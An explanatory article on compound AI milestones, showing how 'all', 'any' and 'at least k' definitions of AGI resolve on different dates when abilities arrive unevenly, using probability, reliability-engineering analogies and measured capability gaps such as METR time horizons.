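# Compound AI milestones: what happens when a definition requires all abilities, or any one, and abilities arrive unevenly

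## What compound milestones and uneven capabilities are

A compound AI milestone is a milestone that consists of two or more separate abilities or tests. Forecasters, survey researchers and people making bets use such milestones to pin down when AI will have reached human level, or when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived. AGI means AI with broadly human-level ability, though definitions differ on nearly everything beyond that. Whoever writes a compound milestone has to decide which abilities go on the list, and also how many of them an AI system must have. It is easy to overlook the "how many", so here is an invented example. One AI system takes tests of four abilities, on a scale where 100 is the level of a competent adult:

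| Ability | Score |
|---|---|
| Exam mathematics | 180 |
| Writing short programs | 150 |
| Running a week-long office project | 98 |
| Household chores, with a robot body | 20 |

Whether this system has reached human level depends on how many of the four abilities the milestone requires, even if everyone accepts the same scores. If it requires any one, the system has reached it, because the mathematics score alone is enough. If it requires all four, the system isn't close, because the chores score would have to rise fivefold. If it requires at least three, the answer depends on the office project. Read literally, 98 falls short, but every test has some error, and a rerun with slightly different projects could easily give 102, so the result is too close to call.

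Each ability on the list is a component. A definition is conjunctive if a system must meet every component ("all of"), and disjunctive if one component is enough ("any of"). A k-of-n definition requires at least k of the n components, so a disjunctive definition has k = 1 and a conjunctive one has k = n. Whether the system above meets a conjunctive definition depends only on its lowest score, and whether it meets a disjunctive one depends only on its highest. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) observes that some people similarly judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that which they choose seems closely related to how capable they think AI is overall.

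A rule that required an average of 100 would instead pass this system, because its four scores average 112 despite the very low one for housework. This is called compensatory scoring, because strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Counting rules don't allow it. Under "at least three", a 180 in mathematics counts as one component, just as a 101 would.

Definitions can also differ on whether a single system must meet the whole requirement. Suppose a second machine scores 110 on chores and zero on the rest. If different systems may share the list, only the office project is now missing, but under a single-system requirement the second machine makes no difference. In 2022 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus proposed a definition that, as *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) summarises it, requires a single system to succeed in at least three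 of five tasks, one of them Steve Wozniak's test of making a cup of coffee.

### Why forecasting questions use lists

A forecasting question is about a future event whose outcome people can check afterwards. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores probability forecasts from thousands of people, mostly uses plain forms such as "Will X happen by date Y?" and "When will X occur?". The resolution criteria are the written conditions that determine the answer. Resolving a question means settling it under those conditions, which only administrators can do on Metaculus. A yes/no question resolves as Yes or No, as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or as Annulled if one of its assumptions turns out false.

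The platform compares resolution criteria to a legal contract because ambiguous wording causes practical problems. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

"When will AGI arrive?" is a poor forecasting question because it doesn't define AGI. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test, and so does the AGI question. Even a clairvoyant who could watch every AI system of 2035 at work couldn't say whether AGI had arrived without knowing what the word means.

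Perhaps no amount of study would supply that meaning. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold has any particular significance, and that this makes AGI unobservable. If that is right, a question writer has to choose a threshold rather than discover one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Rival ways of making AGI measurable can give opposite answers about the same system, and even a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions of access and effort.

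The usual fix for a vague event is to replace it with things people can test. For US decline, the Metaculus guidelines suggest asking whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will lose its status as the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP. These are separate questions, so if the US dropped to second in GDP and nothing else changed, the first would resolve Yes and the other two No. A compound milestone combines the items into a single question. The items don't determine how to combine them, so somebody has to decide in advance whether one out of three counts as decline.

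The Effective Altruism Forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* suggests that, for some purposes, the order and spacing of several capability levels may be more useful to know than the date of one big threshold. But a compound milestone gives a single date, which is easier to quote, bet on and average across a survey.

A list is still a stand-in for what people care about, and it can fail even when it is worded perfectly. Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* separates ambiguous questions, whose criteria allow competing readings, from misaligned ones, whose criteria are clear but don't capture what people want to know. His example of a misaligned question is a contract on the trading site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the contract also required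 confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the contract resolved No. The contract used a conjunctive definition that required both the launch and the confirmation, and only the launch happened.

A single ability can make a list of AGI criteria give a misleading result, whether the list requires any one ability or all of them. A program that got very good at mathematics might satisfy an "any of" list, though few people would accept it as AGI. An "all of" list might stay unmet for years because no robot can fold laundry, even while AI does most office work.

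### The same choice in ordinary words

Many definitions of AGI use a phrase about tasks instead of a list. The phrase still sets k and n, usually implicitly.

The strictest definition requires machines to do every task. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is conjunctive, and n is the number of tasks human workers do. The same surveys ask about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when every occupation could be fully automated. That definition is also conjunctive, but its components are occupations rather than tasks.

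A small qualifier can greatly loosen a definition that requires all abilities. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define AGI as AI that matches or beats humans on "all or almost all cognitive tasks". If there were a thousand such tasks, an AI that fell short of humans on just one would not meet the "all" standard. Under "almost all", it could fall short on fifty and still qualify if the phrase means 95%, or on ten if it means 99%.

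Toner, an AI policy researcher, includes OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" in a list of rival definitions. "Most" suggests more than half, but the result depends on how the work is measured. If all four components count equally, the invented system doesn't qualify, because it clearly beats the competent adult on only two. If the components are weighted by wages and office projects earn 70% of the money, the result depends on the system's score of 98 on office projects, and its brilliant mathematics hardly matters.

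*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind definition that refers to "a wide range of tasks" without giving a number. The paper objects that nobody could build such a system with finite resources. That objection would be odd unless "a wide range" meant nearly everything, but a reader could take it to mean a few dozen tasks. The DeepMind framework is more specific elsewhere. Its "Competent" level requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). That paper's own top grade of generality covers "the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains".

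Each component also needs a pass mark, and "human level" doesn't specify one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a more recent proposal from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), splits cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The median of that sample is presumably easier to reach than the median of skilled adults, so a system could pass a component under one baseline and fail it under the other.

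Burnell and colleagues also give reasons for and against requiring all ten faculties. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, which is a good reason to require all ten. But they also think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to artificial systems. If the list includes an irrelevant faculty, a conjunctive definition still won't be met until a system has it.

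Shortening the list of required abilities can matter as much as changing the rule. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first covered physical activities such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind computing. If household chores are removed from the invented profile, the system still fails the "all" rule, but by two points instead of a wide margin.

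### Where "jagged" comes from

A system has a jagged, or uneven, capability profile when it is far above human level in some areas and below it in others. The phrase goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a Harvard Business School working paper on a field experiment with management consultants. The experiment used GPT-4, then the most capable model available, so its results reflect older technology.

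The later journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes the experiment, which involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half did 18 tasks involved in developing a new product, which the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. The other half worked on a business problem using quantitative data and interviews, which the researchers had selected to be outside those abilities. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

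On the 18 product tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On the business problem, 84% of consultants working without AI got the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. Consultants with AI still scored higher on coherence than those without it, so their wrong answers weren't obviously bad.

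The researchers pictured the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, with tasks that look equally hard to a person falling on either side. The experiment shows that some tasks lay outside the frontier and that skilled people couldn't reliably spot them. It can't show how common such tasks were, because the team went looking for one. Co-author Ethan Mollick wrote in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, on his blog One Useful Thing, that it had been difficult to find a task where consultants would consistently beat the AI.

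The 2023 experiment measured people working with an AI, but later writers apply "jagged" to the AI system itself. In April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly count as "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others, though he said he didn't know whether they were AGI proper. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call models jagged when they perform at expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) uses the term more broadly and lists several kinds of jaggedness, including cases where a larger model or longer reasoning makes results worse. The kind that matters for compound milestones is unevenness from one ability to another.

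The invented profile exaggerates a real pattern. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems have achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot do useful housework, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a success rate of only 12% for robots on real household tasks.

### Even and uneven progress

A component's arrival date is the date AI first meets it. Suppose the four abilities in the example all arrive within one year, with mathematics first in January and household chores last in October. An "any of" milestone then resolves in January and an "all of" milestone in October, so the choice of wording matters little because it shifts the date by only nine months.

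If the abilities instead arrive at different times, with mathematics in year 1, programming in year 2, office projects in year 4 and household chores in year 14, then "any" resolves in year 1, "at least three" in year 4 and "all" in year 14. The strictest and loosest wordings resolve thirteen years apart, although they describe the same machines. Chores are the lagging component, the one that arrives last. They alone determine when the conjunctive ("all") definition resolves, so speeding up the other three abilities would not bring that date forward.

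The claim to test is that the choice between "all", "any" and "at least k" hardly matters if AI abilities advance evenly, but can shift a milestone's date by years if they don't. Toner argues something similar about rival definitions of AGI. Uneven scores at one moment, like the scores of 180 and 20, aren't enough to establish this, because a system can be terrible at something in the spring and good at it by the following winter. The claim depends on how long the weak abilities take to catch up.

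## When "all", "any" and "at least k" definitions resolve

A k-of-n definition always resolves on the k-th arrival date, counting from the earliest, as in the example with arrivals in years 1, 2, 4 and 14. This is because AI has met at least k components by a date t exactly when the k-th arrival date is no later than t. So "any" resolves on the earliest arrival date and "all" on the latest.

Statisticians call the entries in such a sorted list order statistics, and have long studied them. Their work helps because nobody knows the arrival dates in advance. A forecaster has at best a probability for each component, and has to work out a forecast for the whole list from those.

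### The chance by a given date

Write F₁(t) for the probability that the first component has arrived by date t, F₂(t) for the second, and so on. Suppose the components are independent, meaning that news of one arrival wouldn't change the odds on the others. Then:

- P("all" by t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × … × Fₙ(t)
- P("any" by t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)) × … × (1 − Fₙ(t))

The probability that an "any" definition is met is one minus the probability that every component is missing. For "at least k", it is the sum of the probabilities of exactly k arrivals, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n. If every component has the same probability p, the probability of exactly j arrivals is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j components out of n.

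Suppose four components each have an independent 80% chance of arriving by 2030. The chance of meeting an "all" definition is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Exactly one component can be missing in four ways, each with probability 0.8³ × 0.2, which adds another 41 points and brings "at least three" to 82%. "At least two" is 97%, and "any" is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. A forecaster who is fairly confident about every component should therefore expect that an "all" definition will probably not be met by 2030 and that an "any" definition almost certainly will.

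These numbers are for four equally likely abilities. If the probabilities are instead 98%, 98%, 94% and 30%, which still average 80%, the chance of meeting "all" drops from 41% to 27%, while the chance of meeting "at least three" rises from 82% to 93%. For independent abilities with a given average probability, "all" is most likely when the probabilities are equal. "At least three" becomes more likely here because it can be met without the least likely ability.

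### Series, parallel and k-out-of-n systems

Reliability engineers use the same formulas to predict when equipment will break. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three models that correspond to the three kinds of definition. A series system fails when its first component fails, and a parallel system fails when its last one does. An "r out of n" system works while at least r of its n components work, so it is a series system when r = n and a parallel system when r = 1.

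At any single moment, an "all" definition is like a series system, since both need every component. The probability that a series system is working is the product of its components' reliabilities, which is the formula for "all" above. For dates, the pairing reverses because machine parts start out working and then fail, whereas AI abilities start out missing and then arrive. The "all" date is the last of n events, like the breakdown of a parallel system. The "any" date is the first of n events, like the breakdown of a series system.

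*Equivalence of the Hazard Rate and Usual Stochastic Orders for Parallel Systems* (2019) gives the general rule that an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n system has a lifetime equal to the k-th order statistic of its parts' lifetimes. A machine that needs any two of its four parts breaks down when the third part fails, so its lifetime can be modeled in the same way as the date of an "at least three of four" milestone.

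The analogy is weak in one respect, because an engineer can estimate a pump's failure probabilities by running a thousand copies until they break, but each AI ability arrives only once, so its F(t) is somebody's judgment. The three models, as NIST presents them, also assume that components fail independently.

### When abilities arrive together

AI abilities are unlikely to be independent. Mathematics, programming and office work all draw on the same chips, training methods and investment, so a good year for one is probably a good year for the others. But someone who knows nothing about these links can still put limits on the answer.

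The chance that an "all" definition is met in 2030 is between 20% and 80%. Each of the four components has a 20% chance of being missing, so the chance that at least one is missing can't exceed the sum of those, 80%. The chance of having all four is therefore at least 20%. It is at most 80% because "all" can't be likelier than the least likely component. The 41% figure assumes the components are independent.

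Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020) collect the general formulas in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*. With arbitrary dependence, the lower limit for "all" is the sum of the n probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative, which they credit to Fréchet. The upper limit for "any" is the sum of the probabilities, or 1 if the sum is larger, which they credit to Boole. They take the corresponding upper limit for "at least k" from Rüger. In this case, applying Rüger's limit to the missing components gives a floor of 60% for "at least three", which fails only when two or more components are missing. On average 0.8 components are missing, so two or more can be missing at most 0.8 ÷ 2 = 40% of the time.

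Every row of this table gives each component an 80% chance. Only the links between them differ.

| How the four components are linked | "All" | "At least three" | "At least two" | "Any" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 82% | 97% | 99.8% |
| All arrive by 2030 or none does | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Never more than one missing | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Missing only in pairs, one pair at most | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

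Each row adds up to 320%, apart from rounding, because the sum over all values of k equals the expected number of arrivals, which is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 however the components are linked. Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, proves that for machines with identical components, the effects of dependence on the n rules sum to zero at any moment. Links between AI abilities therefore cannot make every version of a compound milestone more likely. If they raise the chance of "all" from 41% to 80%, the chances under the looser rules must fall by 39 points in total.

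Knowing how each pair of abilities is related doesn't determine the probability of "all" either. Even if every pair is independent, that probability could still be anywhere from 32% to 44% by Ramachandra and Natarajan's formulas, because three or four abilities can have a joint pattern that no pair reveals. Torrado likewise finds that such higher-order links can change a system's reliability while every pairwise relation stays the same. The pairwise information is still worth having, because it narrows the range considerably from 20% to 80%.

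Links between components matter less when the components are nearly impossible or nearly certain. If each of the four abilities has a 1% chance of having arrived, the chance of meeting an "all" definition is at most 1% and the chance of meeting an "any" definition is at most 4%, however the abilities are linked. If each has a 99% chance, the chance of meeting "all" is at least 96%. The big disagreements about dependence concern the years in between, when some abilities have probably arrived and others might not have.

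Even when abilities depend on each other, though, an "any" definition never resolves later than an "all" definition. *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (2025) makes the equivalent point about machines: at any given time, a series system is less likely to have survived than a parallel system of the same components, whether or not those components are independent.

### Expected dates

The second case uses arrival dates, because many forecasters think in dates. Four components have independent arrival dates, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 3 years. Each component therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of arriving between 2027 and 2033, and none is expected to be harder than the others.

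Even so, the expected "all" date isn't 2030. The latest of four dates tends to fall well after the mean, simply because four components give four chances for something to run late. For n draws from a standard normal distribution, Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, computes the expected largest value from an integral that simplifies to

n × ∫ x × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ × φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of one draw at x, Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 draws all land below x, and the factor n accounts for the fact that any of the draws could be the largest. By symmetry, the expected smallest value is the negative of the expected largest value.

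In a University of Washington table, the largest of four draws averages 1.029 standard deviations above the mean, and the second largest 0.297 above. With a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 3 years, the expected date is 2026.9 for "any", 2030.9 for "at least three" and 2033.1 for "all". The "any" and "all" dates are more than six years apart, even though the forecaster gave the same forecast for each of the four abilities.

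Adding components widens the gap between the first and last dates, but each addition widens it less. With two components, the first and last dates are about 1.7 years either side of the mean, and with ten, about 4.6 years. Going from ten to fourteen adds only six months on each side. A definition that covers "every task" might contain a thousand tasks, which would put the dates about 9.7 years either side of the mean if the tasks were independent. The real figure is probably higher, because the calculation assumes all the tasks have the same average date.

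### Shared causes and slow components

Now suppose the four dates have a correlation of 0.75 with one another. Each date can be treated as the sum of a shared part, such as the growth of computing power, and a part specific to that ability. The shared part moves all four dates by the same amount, so it can't affect the gap between the first and the last. Only the ability-specific parts can, and they account for 25% of the variance. Their standard deviation is √0.25 × 3, or 1.5 years, half the original 3.

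All the offsets from the 2030 mean therefore halve, which moves the first and last dates to about 2028.5 and 2031.5. In general, if each pair of dates has correlation ρ, the offsets are √(1 − ρ) times those in the independent case. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to get the averages and other moments for any such ρ from the independent case.

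The "all" date becomes less certain even though the gap narrows. Its standard deviation rises from about 2.1 years with independent components to about 2.8, because a slow decade for computing would now delay every component at once.

A shared cause narrows only the part of the gap that comes from chance. Suppose three abilities have a mean arrival date of 2027 and the fourth, perhaps household chores, has a mean of 2039. The overall average is still 2030, and each date still has a standard deviation of 3 years.

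| Rule | Same mean, independent | Same mean, correlation 0.75 | One slow component, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any" | 2026.9 | 2028.5 | 2024.5 |
| "At least two" | 2029.1 | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| "At least three" | 2030.9 | 2030.4 | 2029.5 |
| "All" | 2033.1 | 2031.5 | 2039.0 |

With one slow component, the gap between "any" and "all" grows to about fourteen and a half years. A correlation of 0.75 reduces it only to about thirteen, because faster computing moves the 2027 abilities and the 2039 ability forward together without changing the twelve years between them. If the shared cause helps software more than robots, the gap widens. "At least three" resolves more than a year earlier than it did when all four abilities had the same mean, because the three quick abilities are enough to satisfy it.

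So the size of the gap depends mostly on how far apart the abilities' expected dates are. The next section looks at the measured gaps.

### Which news should move the date

If one component's date moves a little, the expected "all" date moves by that amount multiplied by the chance that the component arrives last. When the four abilities have the same mean arrival date, each has a one-in-four chance of arriving last, so a breakthrough that brings one of them forward by a month brings the expected "all" date forward by about a week.

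The "all" date depends almost entirely on the slow component, chores. Each of the three quick abilities has about a 0.2% chance of arriving last, so a month's progress on one of them brings the expected "all" date forward by less than two hours. If AI met all three tomorrow, the expected date would move forward by about three days. A month's progress on chores would move it forward by almost a month. A forecaster can therefore be right to leave an "all" forecast unchanged through years of large gains in mathematics and programming.

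The forecast for "all" should still move if early progress in mathematics is also evidence about chores. If the dates for the two abilities have a correlation of 0.75 and mathematics arrives three years ahead of its expected date, the expected date for chores should come forward by 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 years, and the date for "all" moves with it. If the two dates are independent, the expected date for chores shouldn't move. Two people who react differently to the same mathematics result may do so because they disagree about whether the method behind it will help a robot load a dishwasher.

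The date for an "any" definition depends only on the components that could arrive first, so a setback in robotics does not change it. For "at least k", the date depends on the components that could arrive k-th.

### One system or several

So far, different systems could meet different components. Requiring a single system to meet the whole definition can delay the date it resolves but can never bring it forward. By the day one system first meets all n components, each component has been met by at least one system, so that day can't be earlier than the last component's arrival date. The same reasoning applies to "at least k".

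The probability that AI systems collectively meet a definition is an upper limit on the probability that a single system does. If the chance that AI systems together cover all four components by 2030 is 41%, the chance that one system does so is at most 41%. The gap depends on whether developers build general or specialised systems. If each new flagship model can do everything its rivals can, requiring a single system makes no difference. If four companies each build a system that specialises in a different ability, the four together satisfy "all", but none alone satisfies even "at least two". The single-system requirement never affects "any", because one system meeting one component is enough.

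The delay also depends on what counts as one system. If a question allows a program that routes each request to a suitable specialist model, four specialists count as one system as soon as somebody connects them. If it requires a single trained model, the delay could last years. A newer model may also lose an ability that an older one had, so that every ability has been achieved at some point but no single model has them all.

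### Errors in resolution

A question resolves on test results, which can be missing or wrong. An ability may go unrecorded because nobody ever runs the test, or a system may pass without having the ability, for instance because the answers leaked into its training data. These two errors affect "all" and "any" definitions very differently.

Suppose each of four tests has a 5% chance of never being run, independently of the others. An "all" question needs all four. The chance that they are all run is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the question has an 18.5% chance of failing to resolve, however good AI becomes. With ten tests, that chance rises to 40%. An "any" question fails to resolve for this reason only if nobody runs any of the four tests.

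Now suppose that AI has none of the four abilities, but each test has a 5% chance of a false pass. An "any" definition has an 18.5% chance of resolving wrongly, because one false pass is enough. The chance is close to zero for an "all" definition, which would need four false passes.

| Rule | Stuck because of missing tests | Wrongly resolved by false passes |
|---|---|---|
| "Any" | 0.0006% | 18.5% |
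| "At least two" | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| "At least three" | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| "All" | 18.5% | 0.0006% |

"At least k" rules that fall between "any" and "all" can tolerate some missing tests and some false passes. Under "at least three", one missing test usually doesn't change the result, and neither do two false passes.

This advantage shrinks if the errors have a common cause, such as a single organisation that runs all four tests or a single leak that exposes all the answers. Statisticians face a similar problem when they test many hypotheses at once and want to limit the chance of k or more false discoveries, called the generalized familywise error rate. *Some Results on Generalized Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures under Dependence* (2025) points out that computing this chance exactly requires the full pattern of dependence, which people typically don't know, and gives upper limits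 that need less information. The simplest limit adds up the individual error rates and divides by k. For three or more false passes on the four tests, that is 20% ÷ 3, or 6.7%, instead of the 0.05% in the table. If every pair of errors is known to be independent, a sharper limit is 0.5%. By the simplest limit, the chance that tests missing an ability block "at least three" could be as high as 10%. For "all", the worst case is 20%, hardly more than the independent figure.

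Missing tests also change the forecast. In the first worked case, each ability was 80% likely by 2030, but an ability counts only if somebody runs the test, which lowers the figure to 76%. The chance of resolving Yes then falls from 41% to 33% for "all" and from 82% to 76% for "at least three", while it stays above 99% for "any".

In the second case, a component whose test is never run has no recorded arrival date. The "all" question then never resolves in 18.5% of outcomes, so it has no expected date. It still has a median, the date by which it has an even chance of having resolved. For the four independent components with a mean of 2030, missing tests push that median from about 2033.0 to 2033.6.

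## How uneven AI systems are, in scores and in years

The widest gap between "any" and "all" so far came from a hypothetical twelve-year wait for household chores. Measuring a real gap in years requires a unit that applies to abilities as different as programming and driving. The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, devised for software tasks.

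A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks on which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. To estimate it, METR times human experts on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

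Even within one field, a time horizon averages over very uneven performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

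### Time horizons in different domains

METR's original tasks all involved software or research. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) examined whether other domains look similar by estimating time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, competition mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
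| Operating a computer through its screen or a web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

Video has no usable time horizon because longer videos are hardly any harder for the models, which already answered more than half the questions about hour-long videos correctly. The models were clearly furthest behind on computer use. OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined on that benchmark to inaccurate mouse clicks, but METR doubts that this explains the poor results on the other computer-use benchmark.

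These estimates are rough. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that success rates fall with task length as steeply as they do on METR's own software tasks, which can produce large errors. The selection of domains is probably a bigger problem. The benchmarks barely test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so the full spread is probably wider than the 100-fold spread it found.

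### From a ratio to a delay

Suppose the time horizon in one domain is R times as long as in another, and both double every D months. The weaker domain then reaches the stronger one's present level after log₂(R) doublings, so

delay = D × log₂(R)

A 50-fold gap in time horizons is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months if horizons double every four months and about 40 months if they double every seven. METR had found a seven-month doubling time on its software tasks, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. With a four-month doubling time, METR's 40- to 100-fold range gives a delay of 21 to 27 months, which fits its description of computer use as about two years behind.

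Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio, an error in the ratio matters less than an error in the doubling time. If a gap that looks 50-fold is really 100-fold, the delay grows by one doubling, or four months. If the doubling time is really seven months instead of four, the delay for a 50-fold gap grows by 17 months. Faster progress also shortens the delay, even when the ratio between the domains stays the same.

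The formula assumes that time horizons grow equally fast in both domains. An example with unequal growth is a milestone that requires week-long tasks (40 hours of human work) in both software and computer use. The software time horizon starts at 100 minutes and doubles every four months, so it reaches 40 hours after 18 months. The computer-use time horizon starts at two minutes.

| Doubling time for computer use | Passes after | Delay behind software |
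|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 41 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 72 months | 53 months |
| 20 months | 205 months | 186 months |

All four rows start from the same 50-fold gap, but the delay ranges from one year to more than fifteen. The last row uses the pace that METR found for Tesla's self-driving. When abilities improve at different rates, the delay also depends on the pass mark, because the difference in pace adds up more as the required task gets longer.

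A forecaster needs the weakest domain's growth rate more than its current score, but the growth rate is harder to find. METR says it had few domains with short time horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

### What happened to the laggard

Computer use seems to have improved a great deal since then. The research organisation Epoch AI reports that people score about 73% on OSWorld, taking a median of about 112 seconds per task, and that the best systems at the time of its comparison scored a little over 40%. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 81.8% on OSWorld 2.0 by September 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on version 2.1 in November. Those are Anthropic's own figures for revised versions of the test, so they aren't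 directly comparable with the 73% that people scored on the original.

Judgment now looks like one of the weaker areas. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR evaluations in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports from these evaluations that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

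Coding and mathematics have an advantage because a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) easy to apply. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because its value might not be clear for a year. If that explanation is right, judgment could lag for longer than computer use did, since a program can usually check computer tasks, such as whether an agent changed the right setting. But a result of "none useful" doesn't show how far away the first useful one is.

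AI agents are also uneven at work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains were about equal for shorter and longer tasks, but success rates still differed widely between kinds of work.

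The odds of success (successes per failure) are about eleven times as high for monitoring as for the serving code. Over those seven months, the odds rose by a factor of almost 3 on the shorter tasks and about 3.5 on the longer ones. If the serving code's odds rose at the same rate, it would reach 79% in roughly 13 to 16 months.

Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is larger and still growing. His blog post *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark predicts task lengths 33 and 41 times longer. If task length doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months.

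Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's human testers come to each task with little background, whereas a company's own researchers know the code and finish the same job sooner, so it counts as a shorter task. Naam cites an estimate that this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would leave a gap of 3.3-fold, or about seven months. His claim that the gap is widening rests on a short period at one company, OpenAI's progress from June to October. The benchmark side of his comparison is also an extrapolation, because METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Naam makes a good case that benchmark time horizons overstate what agents can do at work, but he has weaker evidence that the gap is growing.

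### Broad gains in text-based work

The best evidence for even progress comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study at MIT FutureTech. It turned 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do, into about 12,000 concrete assignments. Each assignment went to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. The study collected over 60,000 ratings.

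Mertens and colleagues distinguish two ways that automation could progress. In a crashing wave, AI fails at nearly all tasks of a certain length, then soon succeeds at nearly all of them. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on tasks of every length. They found a rising tide. Compared with a task at the average success rate of 60%, a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. When they reanalysed METR's software data, the curve relating success to task length was about four times as steep. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and the gains were similar across job families, with a few exceptions. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

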